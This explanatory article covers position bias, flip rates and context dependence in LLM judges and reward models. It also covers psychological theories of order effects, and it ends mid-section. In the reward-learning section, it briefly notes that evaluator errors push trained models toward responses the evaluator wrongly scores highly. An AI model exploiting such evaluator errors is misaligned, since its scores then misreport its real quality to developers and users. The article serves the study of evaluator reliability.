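# Order effects and context dependence in AI evaluators and reward models

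## What AI evaluators do and how a verdict can depend on order or context

An AI evaluator is a machine-learning system that grades the output of other AI systems. Developers use evaluators because chatbots produce open-ended text with no answer key, and because human graders are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

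The same paper reported that GPT-4 sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers it was comparing swapped places, even though their content stayed the same. This defect is an order effect, in which the order of the material changes the evaluator's verdict. Context dependence is the broader term for any influence on a verdict from what surrounds the thing being judged. Some context dependence is a fault and some is what a competent grader should show, and much of the difficulty is in telling the two apart.

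### The evaluators and what goes into them

An AI judge is a language model that someone has prompted to score, compare or rank outputs. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material under evaluation, $C$ is the context (usually a prompt template, sometimes with the earlier dialogue), $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the verdict. The formula is very general, but it shows that the model receives $x$ and $C$ as a single sequence and generates the verdict as a continuation. The mechanism does not separate the words that should determine the verdict from incidental ones.

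A judge normally receives the item, criteria and sometimes a reference answer, and it can return an explanation with its score or choice. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, sort the task into three formats. Pointwise judging takes one response alone, pairwise judging compares two, and listwise judging ranks a whole list. Li and colleagues warn that scores often can't be converted into preferences, or preferences into a ranking. A judge may give one summary a 5 and another a 4, then pick the second when it sees both. It may also prefer the first to the second and the second to a third without preferring the first to the third. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether scores match preferences by averaging two direct scores for each answer and comparing the result with the head-to-head choice. Mismatches were widespread. GPT-5-Chat did better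 than most, but still did poorly on the harder half of the test.

Reward models come from training rather than prompting. Developers fit them to preference data, which are records of the response that a person or an AI labeller chose, and then use their output as the training signal for another model. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the standard scalar design: engineers take a pretrained language model and add a linear layer that turns its internal state into one number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a single response $y$. Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which treats the difference between two scores as the log-odds that the first response wins:

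$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1.

A pairwise reward model reads two responses in one input and picks the better one. Many of these models write out their reasons first, and the literature then calls them generative. The term can mislead, because Pan and colleagues also apply it to a model that reads one response and outputs the probability of the token "yes". Order effects between responses depend much more on whether the responses share an input than on whether the model writes prose.

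Typed decision models, the newest kind of evaluator, return probabilities or scores over options that the caller has declared, and no free text. The company TypeSafe announced one called Jev in September 2026. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, it accepts the state of an application plus a typed question, which can be to choose among options, score against a rubric, or estimate whether a statement is true. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) print complete requests in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*. In one, the caller asks which option contains the funnier text and lists two proverbs under the labels A and B. The model returns a label, a probability for each option and a confidence value. The request needs no conversational prompt, but the options still have an order and labels.

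### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use of AI judges' verdicts is in leaderboards. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) ran five AI judges on the same 4,000 head-to-head comparisons and used each judge's verdicts to rank nine systems. Of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges ordered 2 pairs differently from human voters, two ordered 6 differently, and the fifth ordered about 15 differently (counts derived from the paper's rank correlations of 0.889, 0.667 and 0.167). The result shows how much a published ranking can change with the choice of judge, though it does not concern presentation order, and the paper found all of these correlations compatible with randomly scattered errors.

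Verdicts are also used as training data. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge ranks candidate answers and its rankings replace human labels. This saves money but, as Pan and colleagues note, it also carries the judge's position bias into the data. Suppose a labelling pipeline always lists one system's answers first and the judge favours whichever answer comes first. The dataset will then record a preference for that system's style, and a reward model trained on it will learn to treat that style as a sign of quality.

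In reinforcement learning, a model is trained to increase the score the evaluator gives it. With an outcome reward, the most common arrangement, every token of a response receives zero reward except the last, which receives $R(x, y)$ for the whole response, and training adjusts the model to raise the expected value of $R$. An error in the evaluator therefore misreports the model's performance and also pushes the model towards responses the evaluator wrongly scores highly. Reward models also choose among candidate answers in deployed systems, where a wrong verdict directly affects the answer the user receives.

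### One comparison, two orders

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) gives the full text of a small example in which the task is to provide two rhymes for "Moon". One candidate answers "Soon, Loon". The other answers "Clone, June, Nore, Tune", which has four words instead of two, and two of them don't rhyme with "Moon". The judge sees the first answer as Response A and the second as Response B, and must choose the better one by replying with a single character. The swapped version of the prompt exchanges the two answers and changes nothing else.

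A consistent judge that replies A in the original order replies B after the swap, because "Soon, Loon" has moved from A to B. A judge that replies A both times has reversed its verdict, choosing "Soon, Loon" first and the other text second, so researchers map every reply back to the underlying text before comparing. They do the same with probabilities. If the judge gives displayed Response A a probability of 0.8 in both orders, its probability for "Soon, Loon" has dropped from 0.8 to 0.2.

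Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two answers to an open-ended question, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 judged it more detailed and better. When the researchers swapped the order, GPT-4 picked Vicuna's answer, which now came first.

A single reversal could be chance, since many judges vary a little even on identical input. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ruled this out for four small open-weight judges running without random sampling. Resending 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while reversing the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Other judges vary more on identical input, but swapping the order can still reverse more verdicts than repeating the input does. For one judge of image edits, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) found that 60.9% of verdicts reversed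 on a swap, compared with 10.5% on an identical repeat. The share of verdicts that reverse is called the flip rate, and it is the simplest of several measures of order sensitivity.

### Four things a verdict can depend on

Swapping the order of the candidates shows whether a verdict depends on their position within the input. This dependence can arise whenever candidates are presented together, as in pairwise and listwise formats. Position bias is a systematic preference for a given position, regardless of which candidate occupies it.

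A verdict can also depend on the order of events within the conversation being judged. *Amulet* (2025), which applies AI judges to multi-turn dialogue, puts the instructions first, then the conversation, then the two candidate responses, so the judge processes many turns before the responses it must compare. Extra weight on early turns is called primacy, and extra weight on late turns is called recency. Either could arise if the evaluator updates a running score after each turn, or if it forms a verdict at the end from whatever it can still retrieve. The order of events often should affect the verdict. An assistant that gives a wrong date and later corrects it has served the user better than one that gives the right date and later replaces it with a wrong one, even though both transcripts contain the same two statements.

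A verdict can also depend on the items judged earlier. If a judge has graded fifty essays in one conversation, those essays and grades are still in its context when it grades the fifty-first, and a run of weak essays might make a middling one look good. Judging each item in a fresh context (a new conversation) removes this possibility. This dependence is easy to confuse with the effect tested in an experiment by Agrawal and Mamidi, in which a note beside a text states that a previous automated evaluator selected it. In that experiment the model has not judged any earlier items, and the note is a claim about the current one.

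Finally, a verdict can depend on the alternatives, scale or labels that the evaluator receives, such as whether there is a third response, whether the scale has three levels or seven, whether "no preference" is allowed, and whether the options are labelled A and B or 1 and 2. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" when the act of asking shapes the answer in this way. Each label usually stays with the same position, so simply swapping the texts cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the position. Agrawal and Mamidi separated them by running all four combinations of two texts, two positions and two labels. On summaries, Clef Flash, a typed decision model from Cloudflare, showed no measurable effect of position, but the label B raised a text's probability by 8.2 percentage points. For Jev, the second position raised the probability by 6.1 points, while the label B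 lowered it by half a point.

Recency in a sequence, a preference for whichever passage comes last, is different from date preference, a preference for content labelled as newer. For example, a passage marked "2026" can come first and one marked "2019" last. Researchers can test for position effects by swapping the passages with their dates attached, and for date preference by swapping only the dates. An evaluator might show either effect without the other.

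### What a scalar reward model cannot do, and what it can

A scalar reward model that scores two responses in separate passes cannot favour one for being processed first. When the model computes $r(x, y_1)$, its input contains neither $y_2$ nor any information about the order in which the responses are processed. Swapping the responses only changes the sign of the difference $r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$. Since $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, each response keeps the same probability of winning. This follows from the input format, so it requires no training or correction.

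It covers only position between responses. The score also depends on the prompt $x$, which includes any conversation before the response. Suppose that a long, friendly exchange raised the score of any reply that followed it by a fixed amount $h(x)$. This amount cancels between two replies to the same conversation, so their ranking would not reveal it. It does not cancel when a pipeline compares the score with a fixed cut-off, or compares replies from two different conversations. The ranking can also change if the conversation affects the replies unequally, say by raising the score of whichever one repeats the user's last phrase. Pan and colleagues point to a general reason for concern. A reward model trains on a finite set of texts, so any small change of wording produces a sequence that it has probably never seen, and scores can shift substantially under superficial rewording. Reordering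 earlier turns is also a change to the sequence, and a larger one than most.

### A fault or a proper use of context

An evaluator is at fault if its verdict changes when nothing relevant to quality has changed. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) formalizes this by requiring an unbiased judge to select the better answer both before and after any change to the input that leaves that answer better. If the two answers swap positions, the judge must therefore pick the same answer under its new letter. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, adds that a stable judge's ties should remain ties.

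The reversals in Shaik and colleagues' main experiment can't be dismissed as choices between equally good answers. Each of the 534 pairs had a reference verdict, and the four judges flipped on 31.5% to 50.4% of them. On every flip, one of the two verdicts contradicted the reference. Equal quality is a more plausible explanation for reversals in Zheng and colleagues' test, which used pairs of answers from the same model that even humans could sometimes not tell apart. But even when two answers are equally good, a judge that always picks the first favours whichever system the pipeline lists first, whereas one that picked at random would favour neither in the long run.

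A judge can properly change its verdict when the question changes. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark includes a request to explain the links between GDP, inflation and unemployment, with a follow-up asking for the same "like I'm five". A judge comparing the same two answers is right to rank the technical one higher for the opening request and the simple one higher for the follow-up. A change of rubric can also change the correct verdict. Ba and colleagues use a task that asks for an eight-character password, where one candidate has ten characters and the other eight. Under their standard rubric, the judge only has to pick the better option, and it might prefer the longer password as harder to guess. Under their strict rubric, any material failure to follow instructions should lose, so the ten-character password has to lose.

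Between these clear cases, the test depends on deciding what is relevant, and people can disagree about that. A note that 80% of previous readers preferred a joke is decent evidence that the joke is funny. Agrawal and Mamidi's requests make the note irrelevant by telling the model to judge only the text itself. Without that instruction, it would be hard to call a shift towards the popular joke an error. Graded examples that a developer puts in the prompt to set the standard are meant to influence the verdict, unlike grades left over from earlier, unrelated essays, which may look identical. A third response can expose a mistake in one of the original two, in which case the ranking of those two ought to change.

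Swapping the order of two answers avoids nearly all of this, since hardly anyone would argue that the better rhyme for "Moon" depends on which one came first. The swap is therefore the cleanest test available, but passing it proves little about accuracy, because a judge that called every pair a tie would also pass.

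## Theories of human judgement: running tally, retrieval and constructed preference

A swap test can show that a verdict depends on order, but not how the evaluator reached it. Psychologists and political scientists have long faced the same problem with people. In one theory, people keep a running tally. They form an opinion at the first piece of information, update it with each new piece, and report its current value when asked. In the rival theory, retrieval-based judgement, people often have no opinion until asked, and then build one from whatever they can recall. According to research on constructed preference, the act of asking also shapes the answer.

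### Why recall tells a tally from retrieval

Hastie and Park (1986) linked the running tally to on-line tasks and retrieval to memory-based tasks. In an on-line task, a person judges as the information arrives. In a memory-based task, the person takes in the information for some other reason and only later learns that a judgment is needed. A manager interviewing a job applicant judges on-line. A passenger who chatted with the same applicant on a train, and whom the firm asks for an opinion a week later, has to judge from memory.

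Suppose a hundred people hear the same ten facts about the applicant, five good and five bad, and each later lists the facts they remember. For each person, take the share of good facts among those recalled:

$$m = \frac{G}{G + B}$$

where $G$ and $B$ are the numbers of good and bad facts on the list. If people build their verdicts from recall, someone who remembers four good facts and one bad one ($m = 0.8$) should like the applicant more than someone who remembers one good and four bad ($m = 0.2$). Across the hundred people, $m$ and the verdict should correlate. If people kept a tally, each of them counted all ten facts when they heard them. What they happen to have forgotten since then should make no difference, and the correlation should be close to zero.

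The correlation between memory and judgement is an imperfect test for a running tally. Hastie and Park identified five ways in which the two can be related, and only one of them, in which people judge by what comes to mind, belongs to memory-based tasks. The other four can occur in on-line tasks. Memory and judgement may be independent. People may more easily recall facts that agree with a judgement they have already made, or store facts selectively to fit an early impression. Both produce a positive correlation even though nobody consulted their memory to reach the judgement. People may also remember best the facts that clash with their impression, which tends to make the correlation negative. In practice, on-line tasks mostly produced correlations near zero. Such a correlation is therefore fair evidence for a tally, provided the researcher measured memory well, but a positive one could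 arise in several of these ways.

### Experiments with invented candidates

Lodge, McGraw and Stroh (1989), in *An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation*, ran the test on voters. Interviewers gave 422 adults on Long Island a brochure about a fictional Republican congressman. It listed 40 policy positions, 30 typical of Republicans and 10 typical of Democrats. One group of 100 rated how easy each statement was to understand, a task meant to keep them from forming an opinion of him. The other 322 rated how much they liked each position and were told to form an overall impression as they went. Some of the 322 also read praise or criticism of him from a local civic association. Everyone then took a five-minute vocabulary test, to clear the statements from short-term memory, before evaluating the congressman and trying to recognize his positions. Half did the memory tests before the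 evaluation, which made no reliable difference.

The researchers computed two numbers for each reader. The tally was the number of positions the reader liked minus the number disliked, across all 40. The memory score was the share of liked positions among those the reader attributed to the congressman in the recognition test. A regression then used both numbers to predict the evaluation, with these standardized coefficients:

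| Group | Memory score | Tally |
|---|---|---|
| Rated readability | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Formed an impression, read praise | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Formed an impression, read criticism | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| Formed an impression, read neither | −0.01 | 0.51 |

In the three impression groups, the memory coefficient was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the regression gave no evidence that they used what they remembered. Poor memory does not explain this, because these groups correctly recognized 69% of the Republican positions from the brochure, compared with 55% for the readability group.

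A weakness of this design is that the impression groups were in effect told to keep a tally. They also gave the ratings that made up the tally while reading, whereas the readability group rated the positions only at the end. Some of the gap in the tally column may come from that difference in timing. Even in the readability group, the tally had a slightly larger coefficient than memory, and Lodge and colleagues suspected that some of these readers had formed an impression anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people who intend to judge keep a tally than that people who don't intend to judge rely on retrieval.

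In *The Responsive Voter*, Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995) addressed both the timing of the ratings and the very short delay. They had 356 adults rate 66 policies and personal characteristics before any candidate appeared, so the ratings could not themselves be a running tally. The participants then read a one-page fact sheet on two invented candidates for Congress, with seven issue positions each. Between 1 and 31 days later, a new interviewer reached 211 of them by telephone and asked them to evaluate each candidate and then to report anything they remembered.

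About 54% of the readers could not name a single issue that either candidate had addressed, but most people who evaluated the candidates at both sessions still knew which one they liked. The researchers predicted each evaluation from three variables, all on a scale from 0 to 1: the reader's party, the reader's average earlier rating of all the candidate's proposals (the "message"), and the average rating of the proposals the reader could recall. For the Democrat, the coefficient was 0.38 for the message and 0.15 for recall, and the recall coefficient was only marginally significant. For the Republican, the coefficients were 0.30 and 0.06, and recall had no detectable effect.

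Half the participants had answered more than 50 extra questions after reading, to make them think harder about the candidates. This should have favoured retrieval, and the correlation between recall and evaluation did rise to 0.26 for both candidates. But the correlation between message and evaluation was still higher, at 0.37 for the Democrat and 0.40 for the Republican. There was also slight evidence that people's opinion of the Democrat influenced which of his positions they recalled. That would help explain why election surveys, which cannot control what voters have read, find strong links between remembered reasons and votes. Voters may be looking for reasons that fit an opinion they already hold.

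So information that people can no longer report still affects their opinions. It is less clear whether they store it as a single running number, because nobody observed the tally directly.

### The case for memory

A recall test counts only the facts that the researcher supplied, but people may also have their own inferences and reactions in mind while judging. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, compared a standard recall measure with one that used material the participants had generated themselves, and found a link between memory and judgement only with the self-generated measure. *Memory Strategies Mediate the Relationships Between Memory and Judgment* likewise reports that finding the link requires fuller memory measures than earlier studies used. Near-zero correlations in the older experiments may therefore understate memory's role.

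People also need not retrieve facts one at a time. In an experiment on memory-based judgements of people, *The Effect of the Amount of Information and Its Relevance* (1986) found that the number of traits no longer affected the judgement when the traits were irrelevant to it. The paper explained this by proposing that participants recalled the stored description as a single unit. Someone who retrieves a compact summary in this way would behave much like someone who retrieves a running tally.

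Another complaint concerns realism, because voters in a campaign choose among competing candidates and choose what to read. Redlawsk (2001), in *You Must Remember This*, tested the on-line model in a simulated campaign and found that memory played an important part in the vote in all cases. He concluded that a mixture of tally and memory described voters better than a pure tally. He later summarized his finding as people generally evaluating candidates on-line, but making better decisions when they also remember accurately.

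Redlawsk, in *Hot Cognition or Cool Consideration?* (2002), used the same kind of simulation to examine how people's existing opinions affect the way they process new information. For about 22 minutes, 99 people followed a mock primary with six invented candidates on a computer. Headlines came and went, as in a real campaign, and participants clicked on those they wanted to read. Some had no special instructions. Others knew that they would have to list everything they remembered and justify their vote, which was meant to make them hold off judging and rely on memory.

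Two-thirds of the participants also answered a poll partway through, so Redlawsk knew whom they favoured before they read the rest. Among those without special instructions, people who then read something they disliked about their favourite rated him at 86 out of 100 on average, compared with 77 for people who didn't. In the memory group the pattern reversed, with averages of 69 and 78 respectively. The groups were small (7 to 22 people) and the interaction fell just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.069$). If the result holds up, an early favourable tally can change how much the next fact adds, or even whether it adds or subtracts.

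### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) gives the tally an explicit rule, and it makes nearly the opposite assumption about bad news. In the words of Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people "anchor on the current position" and adjust from there, and the same disconfirming fact has more impact the higher the position it hits. The step-by-step rule is

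$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

$S_k$ is the strength of a belief after $k$ pieces of evidence, from 0 to 1. The term $s(x_k)$ is the value the person gives to the $k$-th piece, and $R$ is the reference point that separates evidence for the belief from evidence against it. When people treat each piece simply as favourable or unfavourable, $R = 0$ and $s(x_k)$ runs from −1 to +1. The weight depends on the current belief:

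$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k) \le R \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k) > R \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the person's sensitivity to negative evidence and $\beta$ is their sensitivity to positive evidence. A strong belief has more room to fall than to rise, so negative evidence changes it a lot and positive evidence changes it little.

Suppose a belief starts at 0.5, both sensitivities equal 1, and two pieces of evidence are worth +0.4 and −0.4. If the positive evidence comes first, its weight is 0.5 and the belief rises by 0.2 to 0.7. The negative evidence then has a weight of 0.7 and lowers the belief by 0.28 to 0.42. If the negative evidence comes first, the belief falls to 0.3, and the positive evidence, now with a weight of 0.7, raises it to 0.58. In both cases the person ends up leaning slightly towards the evidence that came last, which is a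 recency effect.

The gap of 0.16 is no accident of these numbers. For one positive piece of strength $a$ and one negative piece of strength $b$, a little algebra shows that the two final beliefs always differ by

$$\alpha\,\beta\,a\,b$$

wherever the belief started. The gap grows as the two pieces become stronger. It disappears when all the evidence points the same way, because each favourable piece multiplies the remaining distance to 1 by $(1 - \beta s)$, and a product is the same in any order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) drew out this prediction of no order effect under consistent evidence for auditors, who work through evidence about a company's accounts piece by piece.

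*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model and found a recency effect when the evidence was inconsistent, as the rule predicts. The effect was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence differed more in value. It persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task, so it probably wasn't simply caused by participants misunderstanding what the experimenters wanted.

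Other experiments find primacy. In a classic example, cited in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, people who hear good things about someone before bad things often end up with a better opinion than people who hear the same list in reverse. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that researchers broadly agree that order effects exist but disagree about their direction, and that many link primacy to confirmation bias. Redlawsk's voters would fit that account, because early information has more influence if a favourable start weakens the effect of later criticism. With constant sensitivities, the rule above never gives early information more influence than later information.

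A running tally does not have to produce an order effect at all. A plain sum of likes and dislikes, such as the one Lodge and colleagues used, comes out the same in any order. So does textbook Bayesian updating when the pieces of evidence are independent, since it multiplies the current odds by a factor for each piece. A running average can go either way. If $R$ in the rule is the current belief instead of 0, each new item pulls the belief towards its own value:

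$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - S_{k-1}]$$

With $w_k = 1/k$, the tally is the ordinary average, in which all items count equally. With $w_k$ fixed at one half, the last item has half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The absence of an order effect therefore doesn't rule out a tally. Recency isn't proof of one either, since the last items are often also the easiest to remember.

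### Asking after each item or only at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn gave a separate rule for people who wait until the series is over and then make one adjustment:

$$S_k = S_0 + w_k\,[s(x_1, \dots, x_k) - R]$$

The term $s(x_1, \dots, x_k)$ is the combined value of the whole series. If +0.4 and −0.4 cancel, the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. Any order effect must come from how the person combines the items.

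Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that order effects would depend partly on the response mode, meaning when the researcher asks for answers. For short series of simple items, they predicted recency when people answer after every item and primacy when people answer only at the end. For complex items they predicted recency in both cases, reasoning that people who can't hold everything in mind will update as they go even if nobody asks them to. In long series they expected people to tire and become less sensitive to new evidence, which favours the early items.

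The response mode may also change how people form a judgement. Lodge and colleagues argued in 1989 that people keep a running tally when they take in information in order to judge it. Asking for a rating after each item gives them that purpose, so it could create the tally that the researcher then detects.

A person who gives only one answer, at the end, may still have kept a running tally throughout. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* applied the belief-adjustment model to a game of inflating virtual balloons. It notes that players could have updated after every pump, judged by a whole run of successes, or switched between the two. Asking for step-by-step answers doesn't guarantee step-by-step thinking either. Sarnoff, an economist at Princeton, found that people process signals in aggregate even as the signals arrive over time. This violates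 a condition called prior sufficiency, under which a person's current belief contains everything from the past that the next update needs. A pure tally has to satisfy that condition because it keeps no other record of the past.

Recent work on sequential evidence still tends to find that people give extra weight to the last items. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites experiments by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave disproportionate weight to the most recent outcome. This could happen because people update a running tally too strongly or because they remember the latest outcome best.

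### Preferences that the question helps to construct

Both theories so far assume that people are judging one thing and that the question elicits their answer without shaping it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) produced the standard evidence against the second assumption in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value. One bet might give a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many students chose the safer bet when they saw the two together, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when pricing each separately. Of 173 students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher every time they had chosen the safer one.

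No fixed ranking of the two bets can explain both answers. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, because both are amounts of money, and adjust downwards too little. People choosing between the bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds. Slovic later called this "the construction of preference", meaning that people assemble an answer from the features the question makes prominent.

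Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, held the scale constant and changed only whether people saw the options together. He asked students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, $27 against $19. Students who saw only one offered $24 for the smaller, intact dictionary and $20 for the larger, torn one. Hsee calls the two conditions joint and separate evaluation. He argues that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number has little influence until they can compare it with another, whereas anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad.

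Not every such reversal is an error. People learn something about what a good dictionary contains from seeing the second one, so their joint verdict is arguably better. Separate evaluation is better when the comparison draws attention to a difference that nobody would notice in use.

A third option can change how people choose between two others even when nobody should want it, which is harder to defend. Suppose one restaurant has five stars and is 25 minutes away, and another has three stars and is 5 minutes away. Now add a four-star restaurant 35 minutes away. It is worse than the five-star restaurant on both counts, but it has more stars than the three-star one. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that adding such a decoy raised the share of people who chose the option that beats it, here the five-star restaurant.

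This breaks a condition called regularity, which says that adding an option can never make an existing one more popular:

$$P(x \mid \{x, y\}) \;\ge\; P(x \mid \{x, y, z\})$$

Any model that gives each option a fixed positive value $v$ and chooses in proportion to it satisfies the condition, because

$$P(x \mid \{x, y, z\}) = \frac{v(x)}{v(x) + v(y) + v(z)}$$

and a new option only enlarges the denominator. The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of this formula. A decoy effect is therefore evidence that an option's value depends on its company. The effect has limits even in people, however. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found it mainly when numbers described the options, and largely failed to find it when people saw pictures or tried the products.

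Order matters again when people see the options one at a time. In *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, Canic and Pachur (2014) formalized a model in which a person keeps a current favourite and compares each new option with it. The model can produce both primacy and recency, as a simplified version shows. If five options are equally good and inertia gives the current favourite a 0.8 probability of winning each comparison, the first option is chosen with probability $0.8^4$, or about 0.41. The last has to win only one comparison, so its probability is 0.2, and the second, third and fourth have probabilities of about 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16. With twenty options, the first one's probability drops to $0.8^{19}$, or about 0.014, while the last one's is still 0.2.

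In Canic and Pachur's simulations, a sizeable primacy effect likewise required either a fairly short sequence or a lot of inertia. Differences in quality between the options reduced recency and increased primacy. These are properties of the model, and the simulations can't show how often people choose this way. The simulated person remembers only which option is ahead, so the model resembles a running tally but tracks a comparison instead of a separate score for each option.

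### Predictions

The table shows what each theory implies for a human or AI evaluator when a researcher changes one feature of the task. The tally column assumes that the evaluator keeps a separate tally for each option.

| What the researcher varies | Running tally | Retrieval-based judgement | Constructed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of items | No effect under a plain sum or equal average. Recency under Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step rule if the evidence conflicts. Primacy if an early opinion weakens later evidence. | Extra weight on whatever is easiest to recall, often the latest items. Recall predicts the verdict. | An effect if order changes which options or features people compare. Canic and Pachur's model gives the first and last options an advantage over the middle. |
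| Length of the series | Early items keep their influence after people forget them. Primacy in long series if sensitivity falls. | The verdict rests on a shrinking share of the items as more of them become hard to recall. | When options arrive one at a time, the first one's advantage shrinks as the series grows. |
| Response mode | Little change if the person was judging all along. Interim ratings may start a tally where there was none. | Strongest when the request for a verdict comes as a surprise at the end. Interim ratings weaken the link between recall and verdict. | Choosing, pricing and scoring can give different rankings of the same options. |
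| Set of alternatives | No effect on an option's own tally. | An effect only if another option changes what people recall. | Rankings can reverse between joint and separate evaluation. A decoy can raise the share of the option that dominates it. |

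## How order effects are measured and separated from noise

Suppose a judge comparing responses A and B picks A with probability $p_1$ when A comes first and $p_2$ when A comes second. A judge without position bias has $p_1 = p_2$, even if both are far from 0 and 1. Researchers usually see only one or two verdicts in each order, so they have to infer the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$ from counts that also vary by chance.

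### Measures that count verdicts

Repetition stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict on identical input. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, computed it as

$$RS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\max_k c_{jk}}{n_j}$$

where $N$ is the number of queries, $n_j$ is the number of times the judge saw query $j$, and $c_{jk}$ is the number of times it gave verdict $k$. They used three repeats per query, which flatters an erratic judge. One that tosses a coin between two options gives three matching verdicts a quarter of the time and a two-to-one split otherwise, so its average score is 0.75.

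Repetition stability can't detect position bias, even with many repeats, because a judge that always picks whatever comes first scores a perfect 1. A constant bias should therefore produce high test-retest reliability. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an evaluation of 21 judges, reports reliability above 0.95 alongside severe position bias, though it calls this combination a paradox.

Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same response wins in both orders:

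$$PC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\text{same winner in every order of pair } j\}$$

For pairs, the flip rate is $1 - PC$, where $PC$ is position consistency. Shi and colleagues extended the measure to lists by rotating the candidates so that each occupies every position once, and requiring all the verdicts to agree. A judge that chooses at random meets this requirement half the time with two candidates but only one time in nine with three, so the scores for pairs and lists aren't comparable. Position consistency also doesn't measure which position the judge favors.

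Shi and colleagues introduced preference fairness to supply the direction. Let $f$ be the number of pairs on which the judge leaned towards the first place, and $s$ the number on which it leaned towards the second. These include pairs on which it picked a response in one order and declared a tie in the other. The raw score multiplies each count by its share of all the inconsistent pairs:

$$PF_{\text{raw}} = s\cdot\frac{s}{f+s} - f\cdot\frac{f}{f+s} = s - f$$

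The denominators in the formula cancel. Shi and colleagues then rescale the result to run from −1, when every pair goes to the first position, to +1, when every pair goes to the second, which gives $PF = (s - f)/n$. A score of zero can mean that the judge has no position bias, or that it favours the first position on some pairs and the second on equally many others.

Researchers with reference answers can also compare accuracy between orders:

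$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \text{Acc}(\text{correct response first}) - \text{Acc}(\text{correct response second})$$

When order effects are measured as a difference in accuracy, the result depends on how the data are split. Suppose the correct response comes first in half the pairs, and the judge always picks the first response. Its accuracy is 50% in the original order and 50% after every pair is swapped, so the difference is zero. Splitting by the position of the correct response instead gives accuracies of 100% and 0%. The measure needs trustworthy labels, and like preference fairness, it can average out biases that go in opposite directions.

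### How much disagreement noise can produce

If the judge draws each verdict independently and has two options, its expected flip rate on a pair is

$$F = p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)\,p_2$$

A judge that picks A with probability 0.6 in either order has no position bias, yet its verdict changes in $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 48\%$ of swapped pairs. A raw flip rate is therefore not a measure of position bias. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports swap inconsistency as positional bias, with rates of 25.3%, 44.4% and 76.2% for three models. Noise alone can't push the expected rate above 50% with two options, or above two-thirds if ties are allowed. The 76.2% rate therefore shows an order effect, but the other two could in principle be noise.

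Repeating the same order gives the missing baseline. Two identical requests disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$ when A is first and $2p_2(1-p_2)$ when A is second. Averaging the two and subtracting the result from the flip rate leaves

$$F - \big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big] = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

For each pair, the rate at which verdicts change when the order is swapped, minus the average rate at which they change when the same order is repeated, equals the squared difference between the evaluator's probabilities of choosing a given response in the two orders. Because the difference is squared, a bias toward the first position on some pairs doesn't cancel a bias toward the second on others when the results are averaged. The calculation needs at least four calls per pair, two in each order.

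Preference fairness removes noise differently, because chance reversals are as likely to favour the first position as the second and so cancel out. With two options, the expected score is the average of $p_2 - p_1$. The table applies these formulas to four imaginary judges.

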